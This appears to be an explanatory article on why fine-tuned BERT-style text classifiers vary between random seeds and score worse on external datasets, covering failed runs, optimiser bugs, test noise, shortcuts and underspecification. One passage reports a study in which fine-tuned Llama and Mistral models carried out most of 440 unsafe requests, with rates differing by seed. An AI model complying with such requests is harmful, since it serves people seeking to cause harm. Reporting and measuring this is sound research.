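# Why fine-tuned text classifiers vary on external datasets, and whether bagging and ensembles help

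## Fine-tuned text classifiers and the two ways of testing them

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "aggressive" or "not aggressive" for a social-media post. Since about 2018, the standard way to build one has been to take a language model that already captures broad statistical patterns of the language and fine-tune it, which means training it further on some thousands of labelled examples. Developers then test the classifier on labelled texts that they kept back from the same collection. Even a classifier that scores well on this test may do far worse on a second collection that differs only a little, such as posts from another platform or similar posts labelled by other people. How much worse can change when the developers retrain the classifier and alter only the random numbers used in training.

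Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two multilingual models on social-media datasets labelled for joy, sadness, anger and fear, then tested every model on its own dataset and on the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.717 on the model's own dataset to 0.553 on the others for one model, and from 0.690 to 0.596 for the other. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, mattered much less. The best and worst of three runs differed by about 0.02 on average. Seeds can matter much more, however. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of one classifier that scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from the training source, but between 0% and 66% on one type of external example.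 A drop in the average score and variation between runs are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### How a BERT-style classifier is made

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language model of the same name, built at Google. The model is an encoder, which takes in a whole passage at once and turns it into lists of numbers, whereas a chatbot's model produces text one piece at a time. BERT's first training, called pretraining, needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the word pieces in the training text and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the text. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The smaller version has 110 million adjustable weights and the larger has 340 million.

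To make a classifier, a developer adds one new layer at the end. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the encoder's final list of numbers for that marker, call it $c$, stands for the text as a whole. The new layer is a table of weights $W$ with one row per label, and the classifier computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc),$$

where softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Pretraining supplies the weights of the encoder, but $W$ has to start from random values. It is tiny. In the set-up of Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, it held 2,048 of the 340 million weights, or 0.0006%.

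Training then runs through the labelled texts in small batches, 32 at a time in the original recipe. After each batch, the procedure compares the predicted probabilities with the correct labels and slightly adjusts all the weights, including the encoder's, to reduce the error. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Devlin and colleagues used three, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. They also noticed that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted training several times, with a new output layer and a new order of examples, and kept the run that did best on the validation data. The problem of variation between seeds has therefore been known since the method was introduced. The next section explains why such small random differences matter.

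Many developers now use scores on a validation split to decide when to stop training. Risch and Krestel, in *Bagging BERT Models for Robust Aggression Identification*, had about 6,000 posts in each of three languages for a 2020 competition. They usually set aside 10% of the training posts, checked the score on them every 40 batches, and stopped after two checks without improvement or after ten epochs. Each run drew its own 10%, so changing the seed also slightly changed the training data. Piccolo and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs, checked after each one, stopped after five checks without improvement, and then went back to the best version so far. In both cases the validation texts come from the same collection as the training texts, so the decision to stop doesn't take any other collection into account.

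### Why encoders are still in use

These models are small and old-fashioned by the standards of 2026, but many people still fine-tune them. BERT's smaller version alone had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq* (2025). Encoders also work as filters around larger models. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) presents a moderation filter made by fine-tuning every weight of ModernBERT-large, a recent successor to BERT. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes another, which has up to 16 times the throughput of filters that generate text but scores 1.7 points lower than the best of them on harmful prompts.

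Developers usually choose fine-tuned encoders over prompting larger models for reasons of cost, speed and privacy. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, estimated that a million classifications cost roughly $5 to $33 with fine-tuned encoders and $192 to $2,702 with prompts to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. On short film-review sentences, the encoders typically took 98 to 147 milliseconds on a two-core server, while the larger models took 326 to 1,394 milliseconds. On full-length reviews, the speed advantage over GPT-4o mostly disappeared. Developers can also run an encoder in-house, which matters when the texts are sensitive. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, found that an encoder with 110 million weights scored 0.831 at recognising posts about anxiety, without sending any posts to an outside provider, compared with 0.846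 for a leading commercial model.

The cost argument for encoders has weakened within the year. In autumn 2026 several companies released "decision models", services that take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer. Piccolo and colleagues paid about $0.02 per thousand short posts for two of these services. That is $20 per million, which is within the price range for encoders. The median answer took less than a quarter of a second.

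The remaining reason to fine-tune a classifier is accuracy on a particular set of labels. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a BERT model with thousands of training examples beat a large model with eight examples in its prompt at detecting how German newspapers framed climate change. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) ran a wider test in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, using 46 test sets from published papers and replacing each paper's method with a decision model that had seen no labels. The decision model matched or beat the published score on 12 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had trained on the task's own labels. They judged that the most common reason for a shortfall was a convention among the annotators that the label's name did not reveal. However, encoders are no longer the strongest models to fine-tune.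 With 500 labels, encoders closed a median 59% of the gap between the untrained decision model and the published method, while an open model with 27 billion weights closed 97% but took nearly three times the computing time.

Fine-tuning therefore partly teaches a classifier the conventions of one dataset, which is undesirable if the classifier is meant for other datasets. Piccolo and colleagues' results fit this. Their three best systems without training scored within about a point of an encoder tested on the dataset it was trained on, though a gap of four or five points remains possible. They beat encoders trained on other datasets by 8 to 15 points.

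### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the correct label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the rest. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of nine English language tasks that supplies much of the evidence on fine-tuning. In one of these tasks, the classifier must decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, and in 68% of the pairs they do. A program that always answers "yes" is therefore right 68% of the time without comparing the sentences at all.

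F1 looks at one label at a time. Precision is the share of the program's "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. Even so, the always-yes program gets an F1 of 0.81 for "yes" because its recall is perfect. Its F1 for "no" is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, here 0.40. Weighted F1 counts each label in proportion to its frequency, which gives 0.55. The choice of average matters when comparing studies. Risch and Krestel report weighted F1, which the most common class dominates, while Piccolo and colleagues report macro-F1, which counts rare and common emotions equally.

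Macro-F1 can also be unreliable when a class has very few examples. Two of Piccolo and colleagues' test sets contain only one and two texts labelled "fear", respectively. A quarter of the score on each set therefore depends on one or two posts, and leaving out that class raises every system's score on those sets by 0.10 to 0.19. Some of what looks like poor performance on a new dataset can come from the scoring.

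### Internal and external tests

Internal validation means testing on held-out examples from the same collection as the training data. An external dataset is labelled data for the same task from another source, period, platform or group of annotators. McCoy and colleagues use the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" for much the same contrast.

The best-studied task for comparing the two is natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Given "The dog is asleep on the sofa", the sentence "The dog is on the sofa" follows (entailment), "The dog is running outside" cannot be true (contradiction), and "The dog is old" might or might not be true (neutral). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 such pairs with a built-in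 external test. The pairs come from ten genres, such as fiction, government reports and telephone calls, but only five appear in the training data. The "matched" test set uses those five genres, and the "mismatched" set, which is the external test, uses the other five.

Accuracy drops only slightly on the mismatched test. The smaller BERT scored 84.6% on matched genres and 83.4% on mismatched ones, and an older model that Williams and colleagues tried went from 72.3% to 72.1%. However, that older model scored only 60.7% on an earlier inference dataset, which other researchers had collected in largely the same way but from image captions. A model of the same design scored 86.7% there after training on the captions. So external datasets can differ from the training data a little or a lot, and a measured drop in accuracy applies only to the pair of datasets used to measure it.

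### Spread and external drop

The following numbers are invented. A team fine-tunes the same model three times, changing only the seed, and tests each run on both kinds of data.

| Run | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 62 |
| 2 | 91 | 78 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 90.3 | 70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 8 |

The external drop is the average internal score minus the average external score, here about 20 points. The spread is how much the scores on one test set differ between runs. The standard deviation is 8 points on the external data and well under 1 on the internal data. A team that trained only once would have seen a drop of 13, 20 or 28 points, depending on the seed, and could not have known how much of it was due to chance. Even with three runs, a standard deviation of 8 leaves the external average of 70 uncertain by four or five points.

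Now suppose a method makes every run score 70 externally. The spread is gone, but the drop is still 20 points. If better training data instead raises the three external scores to 74, 90 and 82 and leaves the internal scores unchanged, the drop shrinks to about 8 points, but the next run's external score is as hard to predict as before. Which method is more useful depends on whether the team is more concerned about the spread or the drop.

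Part of any measured spread between runs comes from the test set, because two equally good runs will err on different texts and so score somewhat differently on a few hundred of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated the size of this effect on GLUE's news-sentence task, using 1,000 fine-tunings of each size of BERT. The smaller BERT's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimated that this would fall to 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar test pairs. For the larger BERT the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, which indicates that its runs differed in quality.

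Spread and drop roughly correspond to the statistical terms variance and bias. If the same model is fine-tuned many times, each time on a fresh sample of labelled texts and with a new seed, variance is how much the resulting predictions differ from one another, and bias is how far their average is from the correct answer. The match is loose partly because two runs can both score 90 but err on different texts, which is variance without any spread in the scores. Variance also lowers accuracy somewhat on average, so it can account for part of a drop.

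Risch and Krestel describe fine-tuned BERT models as having low bias and high variance, because the models fit their data well but their F1 varied by up to five points between runs. Bagging is meant to reduce this variance by training several models on different resamples of the data and combining their predictions. But the evidence for low bias is good scores on data from the same source as the training data. If every run has learned the same annotators' habits, every run will make the same mistakes on a dataset labelled by annotators with different habits, and averaging the runs will not remove those mistakes.

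## Why repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset gives different models

Two fine-tuning runs with the same recipe start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same labelled texts, so they differ only because of random numbers. On a dataset of a few thousand examples, this randomness can determine whether a run produces a usable classifier.

### What the seed controls

The seed sets the starting point of a random-number generator. The training program uses this generator to draw the starting weights of the output layer $W$, usually from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. It also uses the generator to shuffle the training texts, which determines which texts share a batch and the order of the batches. Another use is dropout, which sets a random share of the model's internal values (typically a tenth) to zero at each training step so that the model does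 not come to depend on any one of them. Some projects, such as Risch and Krestel's, also use the generator to choose the validation split.

Fixing the seed is a common response, but it doesn't help much. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, points out that the machine-learning library TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. Even when a fixed seed reproduces a result exactly, it doesn't show what results other seeds would give. Of the 85 language-processing articles Bethard reviewed, 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

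### How a small difference grows

Take two runs that differ only in the starting weights $W$. Write $y$ for the correct answer to a text, as a list with 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The correction that passes back from the output layer to the text's summary $c$ is then

$$W^{\top}(p-y).$$

So $W$ determines the direction in which the first batch changes the encoder, and two random versions of $W$ change it in unrelated directions. After this step, the two encoders differ slightly and produce slightly different summaries of the next text. Those summaries lead to different corrections to $W$, which make the encoders change differently again at the following step.

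The optimiser, which updates the weights, magnifies this. BERT is usually trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient (how fast the error changes as that weight changes) by a running measure of that gradient's usual size. Early in training, a weight with a tiny gradient therefore moves about as far as one with a large gradient. If a weight's gradient is slightly positive in one run and slightly negative in the other, the two runs move that weight a full step in opposite directions.

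The order of the examples matters partly because the learning rate, which scales every step, changes during training. In the standard recipe, it rises during the first tenth of training and then falls steadily to zero. A batch that comes near the peak changes the model much more than the same batch would at the end, and the late steps are too small to undo the early changes. Runs can also end with different weights because a model with hundreds of millions of weights can fit a few thousand examples in many ways.

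### The best run and the expected run

In the 2018 instructions for BERT's code, Devlin and colleagues warned users to expect accuracy anywhere between 84% and 88% when repeatedly fine-tuning the smaller BERT on MRPC. This news-sentence task from GLUE has about 3,600 training pairs.

In early 2020, Dodge and colleagues made the first large measurement of this variation by fine-tuning the larger BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks: MRPC, RTE (whether one sentence follows from another, 2,500 training examples), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical, 8,600) and SST (whether a film-review sentence is positive, 67,000). One random seed set the output layer's starting weights, and another set the order of the training examples. They ran all 625 combinations of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 orders on each of the three smaller tasks, and 225 combinations on SST.

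The standard deviation of the validation score was 6.1 points on MRPC, 6.9 on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.28 on SST. CoLA's score is the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, multiplied here by 100. The output layer and the data order affected the score about equally. On RTE, the standard deviation averaged 6.6 points among runs with the same output layer and 6.7 among runs with the same order.

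Those two figures are surprisingly close to the total of 6.9. If the two sources contributed equally and did not interact, fixing one would halve the variance and lower the standard deviation to about 4.9. Most of the variation must therefore have come from particular combinations of output layer and order, or from dropout, which this experiment did not control. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) later tied dropout to the seed for the order and ran a 10-by-10 grid on RTE. They also found that fixing the output layer left about as much spread as fixing the order and dropout.

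This makes it doubtful that a team could find a lucky output layer and keep reusing it. Dodge and colleagues did find that one of their output layers came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. They also found significant differences between the best and worst seeds on every task, both for output layers and for data orders. But they picked those seeds after seeing the scores, and 25 seeds make 300 pairs. Multiplying each p-value by 300 leaves only two of the eight comparisons below 0.05.

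The best run was far better than a typical one. On RTE, the best of the 625 runs reached 77.3%, compared with 70.0% and 70.4% in earlier publications for the same model. On CoLA, the best run reached 67.6, compared with 62.1 and 60.6. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) used nearly the same recipe with 25 seeds and reported an average of 50.9% on RTE, with a best run of 67.5%. The average better indicates what a team will get from a single run.

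Training many runs and keeping the best partly helps, and Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting. But choosing from too many runs can produce a worse model. Zhang and colleagues took 50 finished runs per task, repeatedly drew some at random, kept the one with the best validation score, and looked up its score on separate test examples. As they drew more runs, the winner's validation score kept rising, but its expected test score eventually fell because they were increasingly picking runs that did well on the validation examples by luck. They advise five or ten runs.

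Bad runs are often recognizable early in training, so stopping them saves computing time. In Dodge and colleagues' data for MRPC, the best way to use the computing time of 20 full runs was to start 41 runs, train each for 30% of the full length, and finish only the 11 most promising.

### Failed runs

Much of this spread comes from runs that fail outright. On MRPC and RTE, the scores form two clusters, one of classifiers that work and one of runs that do about as well as always predicting the most common label. Mosbach and colleagues call a run failed if its final accuracy is no higher than that baseline, which is 53% on RTE. Zhang and colleagues ran the original recipe on RTE with 50 seeds, and 48% of the runs scored below 55%. The problem mostly affects the larger BERT, and Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in the smaller one.

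Failed training runs make the standard deviation hard to interpret. Mosbach and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.5 points on RTE and 25.6 on CoLA under the original recipe. Most of the RTE runs failed and therefore scored alike, so the lower figure does not mean that training was more stable on RTE.

A failed run has not learned the training data either. Its training error stays near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the value for a classifier that gives each of two labels a probability of one half. To find out why, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the gradients in each layer. Training computes these from the output backwards, through 24 layers in the larger BERT. In a failed run on RTE, the top layers received sizeable gradients but the lower layers received almost none, a problem called vanishing gradients, so most of the encoder stopped changing. In a successful run, the gradients were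 also small for the first 70 steps, but then they grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. The researchers compared only one run of each kind in detail, but they saw the same pattern in RoBERTa and ALBERT, two close relatives of BERT.

Researchers had offered two other explanations. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what the model learned in pretraining. Failed models had become worse at predicting hidden words, but the damage was in roughly the top 10 layers. Since these models had also learned nothing about the new task, Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failure caused the forgetting.

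The other explanation was the small number of training examples. To test it, Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, one run failed on CoLA and none on the other two tasks. A fourth dataset, SciTail, which consists of science questions, shows the size of the effect:

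| Training on SciTail | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 23,596 examples, 3 epochs | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 epochs | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 epochs | 87.5 | 0.9 |

A small dataset does lower the average, and more steps recover only part of that. But the wild variation came from stopping too soon.

### The missing correction in the optimiser

Both 2020 papers traced many of the failures to a detail of Adam. The optimiser keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. Both averages start at zero, so both are too small at first. Adam's inventors included a correction for this, but the version that came with BERT left it out. Without the correction, the step number $t$ is too large by the factor

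$$\frac{1-0.9^{t}}{\sqrt{1-0.999^{t}}}.$$

Without the correction, the optimiser's first step is 3.2 times the intended size. This factor climbs to about 6.6 around the twelfth step and then falls slowly. Zhang and colleagues' runs on RTE lasted about 230 steps, and the learning rate peaked after about 23. The uncorrected steps were six times the intended size at that peak and still twice the intended size at the end of training. On a dataset like MNLI, which takes more than 30,000 steps, the factor is close to 1 for almost all of training. As expected, Zhang and colleagues found that the correction made no difference there.

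Mosbach and colleagues' remedy is to switch the correction on, keep the learning rate small and train for 20 epochs, until the training error is almost zero. They compared it with the original recipe over 25 seeds each:

| Task | Original recipe: average (SD), best | Corrected and longer: average (SD), best |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 (4.5), 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7), 71.1 |
| MRPC, F1 | 84.0 (3.9), 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8), 91.7 |
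| CoLA, Matthews correlation × 100 | 45.6 (25.6), 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8), 65.3 |

On MRPC and CoLA the best run hardly changed. The averages rose because the bad runs disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues tested three changes. The correction alone removed most of the failures and brought RTE to an average of 69.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over 20 seeds. They suspected that BERT's top layers were too specialised for the pretraining task to be a good starting point, so they reset the top one to six layers, depending on the task, to random weights before fine-tuning. The RTE average rose to 72.6% and the standard deviation fell to 1.6. Training for more steps instead gave an average of 72.3% and a standard deviation of 1.9, and doing both gave 73.1% and 1.3. The remedies clearly overlap, since each provides some of the same benefit as the others. Several earlier techniques for stabilising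 BERT also lost most of their advantage once Zhang and colleagues restored the correction.

On CoLA, neither fresh top layers nor longer training reduced the spread. The correction does not eliminate the spread for other pretrained models either. With the correction, ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, still had a standard deviation of 20 points on CoLA, with or without fresh top layers. RoBERTa's standard deviation on RTE was 12 points, which fresh top layers cut to 1.4.

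Later studies generally start from the corrected training setup. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023), for instance, used the corrected optimiser and five epochs as its standard settings. Anyone reading an older study should check which version of Adam it used, since one common library made the corrected version its default only in July 2019.

After the repairs, scores on these tasks still have a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 3 points. Better optimisation probably won't remove this variation. Mosbach and colleagues followed ten successful RTE runs for 20 epochs and plotted the final scores of 450 models trained with various settings. Models with the same near-zero training error still scored noticeably differently on the validation examples. Longer training did no harm, even at a training error of 0.00001.

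### How much of the remaining spread is test-set noise

A score on a few hundred examples is itself an uncertain measurement. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of all possible texts, its score on $n$ randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

RTE's validation set has 277 examples. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 277} \approx 0.028$, or 2.8 points, so it could easily score 67% or 73%. Zhang and colleagues split this set in half to get separate test data, which left 139 examples and raised the standard error to 3.9 points.

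This formula is for one classifier and a fresh set of texts. It overstates the noise in the difference between two runs scored on the same texts, because both runs get the easy texts right and the hardest ones wrong, and only texts that exactly one run gets right affect the difference. If there are 40 such texts among the 277, and run A is right on 24 of them and run B on 16, A leads by 8 texts, or 2.9 points. If the runs were equally good, each of the 40 texts would be equally likely to favor either run, and the lead would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ texts, or 2.3 points. So a lead of 2.9 points is weak evidence that A is better. This comparison is called McNemar's test. If the runs had been scored on separate test sets of the same size, the standard deviation of the difference would have been 3.9 points.

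The same reasoning shows how much spread to expect among runs that are all equally good. On a task with two labels, if a typical pair of runs disagrees on a share $d$ of $n$ examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$, and each single score has one of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

Mosbach and colleagues still had a spread of 2.7 points on RTE. Test-set noise could explain all of it only if pairs of runs disagreed on about 40% of the examples, nearly as many as two classifiers with unrelated errors would. If they disagreed on 20%, noise would account for 1.9 points. Because variances add, the remaining real spread would also be about 1.9 points.

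This can be checked against the disagreement that Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They then measured the spread of the scores (which they call the macro effect of the seed) and how often two runs gave the same answer to the same example (the micro effect). The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

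| Task | Test examples | SD of accuracy | Two runs disagree on | SD expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 40,430 | 0.07 | 4.0% | 0.07 |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 5,463 | 0.16 | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 1,886 | 0.24 | 5.2% | 0.37 |
| MRPC | 408 | 0.93 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| RTE | 277 | 0.47 | 7.2% | 1.14 |
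| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 1,200 | 2.83 | 20.9% | 0.93 |

On the first five tasks, the scores vary no more than they would if all five runs were equally accurate. WiC is the only task where the runs differ in quality by more than noise can explain. Five seeds is a small sample, but the result agrees with the previous section's estimate that most of the smaller BERT's spread on MRPC would disappear with unlimited test pairs. The runs still produce different models, since two classifiers that both score about 90% on MRPC give different answers to one sentence pair in thirteen.

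Mosbach and colleagues give the two kinds of stability a precise form. Let $A$ stand for the random choices in training. The usual measure is the variance of the accuracy, $\mathrm{Var}_A[\text{accuracy}]$. The alternative takes each example in turn, measures how much the correctness of the answer varies between runs, and averages over the examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\mathrm{Var}_A\left[\mathbb{1}_{f_A(x)=y}\right]\right].$$

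The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the run's answer $f_A(x)$ is correct and 0 otherwise. With two labels, this quantity is half the rate at which two runs disagree. It can be large even when the variance of the accuracy is almost zero.

### Failed runs and seed spread in more recent models

Fine-tuning runs were still failing in 2025. Zhou and colleagues trained on two versions of RTE, one from GLUE and one from SuperGLUE, a later and harder benchmark. The training sets were almost the same size, and both set-ups used ten epochs and the same batch size, but the SuperGLUE set-up used twice the learning rate. Mean accuracy was 84.0% on the GLUE version, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 69.6% on the SuperGLUE version, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three runs near 84.5% and two near 47% would produce the SuperGLUE figures, so two of the five runs very probably failed.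 On MultiRC, a reading task with 27,000 training examples, the standard deviation was 12.2 points, and the figures are consistent with one failed run in five. Across all their tasks, training set size correlated only weakly with the spread (−0.25). They also found that no seed was reliably better than the others, including 42, which some practitioners believe to be lucky.

Seeds also matter for models that generate text, although the evidence is thinner and the tests are not classification tasks. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 1 and 7 billion weights on ordinary question-and-answer data, using five seeds per set-up. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model carried out. In the most extreme case, two models trained the same way except for the seed complied with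 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that gap is noise, because the models chose their words partly at random, the standard error on 440 requests is about 2 points, and this was the widest gap among many set-ups.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar spread in a much larger model. They taught a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek test questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the training data or the recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The low score looks more like a partial failure than ordinary variation, because the model from that run left out the requested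 answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the standard deviation at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They also worked out how many runs of each recipe a fair comparison would take. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes when runs have a standard deviation $\sigma$, one needs about

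$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

runs of each. For their largest effect, 6.3 points, that came to 11 runs per recipe, and for an effect of 3.2 points about 40, which they could not afford. Small classifiers need as many runs, though each run is far cheaper. With the 2.7 points that remain on RTE after the repairs, detecting a two-point improvement would take nearly 40 runs of each method.

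## Why models with equal validation scores differ on external data

When failed runs are excluded, fine-tuned classifiers score within a few points of one another on held-out texts from the training collection, and within about one point on a large dataset such as MNLI. They can still have learned different rules for choosing a label. Held-out texts reveal the difference only where the rules give different labels, and a collection may contain very few such texts.

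### A shortcut that costs one point internally and fifty externally

Suppose a team wants to detect aggressive posts, defined as posts that attack somebody. In the team's collection, nearly every attack contains a swear word and hardly any other post does, so the rule "a post with a swear word is aggressive" agrees with this definition on 99% of posts. The swear-word rule is a shortcut, meaning it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

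A classifier that follows the true rule scores 100% on held-out posts, and one that follows the shortcut scores 99%. The team then tries both on a gaming forum where players swear at their own mistakes and insult each other in clean language, so the two rules agree on only half the posts. The first classifier still scores 100%, but the second scores 50%.

Real classifiers usually fall somewhere in between. If a run follows the shortcut on a share $\lambda$ of the posts where the rules conflict, its scores are

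$$\text{internal} = 100 - \lambda, \qquad \text{external} = 100 - 50\lambda.$$

Each 0.1-point difference on the internal test corresponds to a 5-point difference on the external test. Two classifiers' scores on any dataset can differ by at most the share of texts they label differently, so a validation set with few conflicting texts barely constrains $\lambda$.

The one-point gap is also hard to detect in practice. A validation set of 600 posts contains about six on which the rules conflict. If two runs disagree on 7% of posts for unrelated reasons, sampling noise alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The training data may not prevent a model from relying on the shortcut either. About 54 of the 5,400 training posts contradict it, but a model with 110 million weights can fit those as exceptions and use the shortcut for the rest.

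### The argument from underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) generalized this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. A procedure that considers only the held-out score chooses arbitrarily among these models. Some of them may follow the true rule, but nothing in the procedure favors them.

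One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. Both $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 20$ give a growth rate of 0.25, so they fit the early data equally well. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 15% with the first pair and 53% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting value of $D$ determined which forecast they got.

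D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which a model can't get the best internal score without using the misleading feature. In one example they cite, a classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so a model that didn't use them would have scored worse on similar photographs. Every well-trained model should share such a defect. If a defect comes from underspecification, however, its severity should vary between models that differ only in the seed. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrain a model with several seeds, check that the internal scores stay similar, and compare the runs on external tests.

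Correcting a structural failure usually reduces internal accuracy, but correcting underspecification need not, because better models with the same internal score already exist. In one of the paper's medical examples, a model that predicted kidney injury from hospital records was sensitive to the time of day, and a version trained without the timestamps did just as well on the internal test. However, picking the better model requires information that the training data doesn't contain, such as which features are irrelevant.

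A test with several seeds can miss underspecification because, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, changing the seed explores only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$. A defect that all runs share is therefore not necessarily structural, since the data may allow a better model that none of the seeds produced.

### One hundred runs on the HANS sentences

The most detailed measurement for a text classifier is still the 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI for three epochs, using the original code. All runs used the same pretrained encoder and training pairs, and differed only in the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples.

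On MNLI's matched development set, all 100 runs scored close to 84%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Every run was right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and every run was wrong on another 526, about a third of a typical run's errors. Some of those 526 are probably mislabeled.

The external test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and other colleagues had built to expose three shortcuts. In MNLI, when the second sentence follows from the first, the two tend to share many words, as in "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him". A classifier can exploit this in at least three ways:

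- **Lexical overlap:** it assumes that a sentence entails any sentence made from its own words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** it assumes that a sentence entails any unbroken string of words inside it. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** it assumes that a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

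For each shortcut, HANS has five types of pair where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. The only answers are "follows" and "does not follow", so guessing scores 50%.

When the shortcuts gave the right answer, the runs averaged 96% to 99% on the three groups. When the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, the runs averaged 28% on lexical overlap, 5% on subsequences and 13% on constituents. They differed most on lexical overlap, scoring from 5% to 55%. The table shows the five types of pair in that group, in all of which the second sentence does not follow from the first.

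| Type | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
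| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
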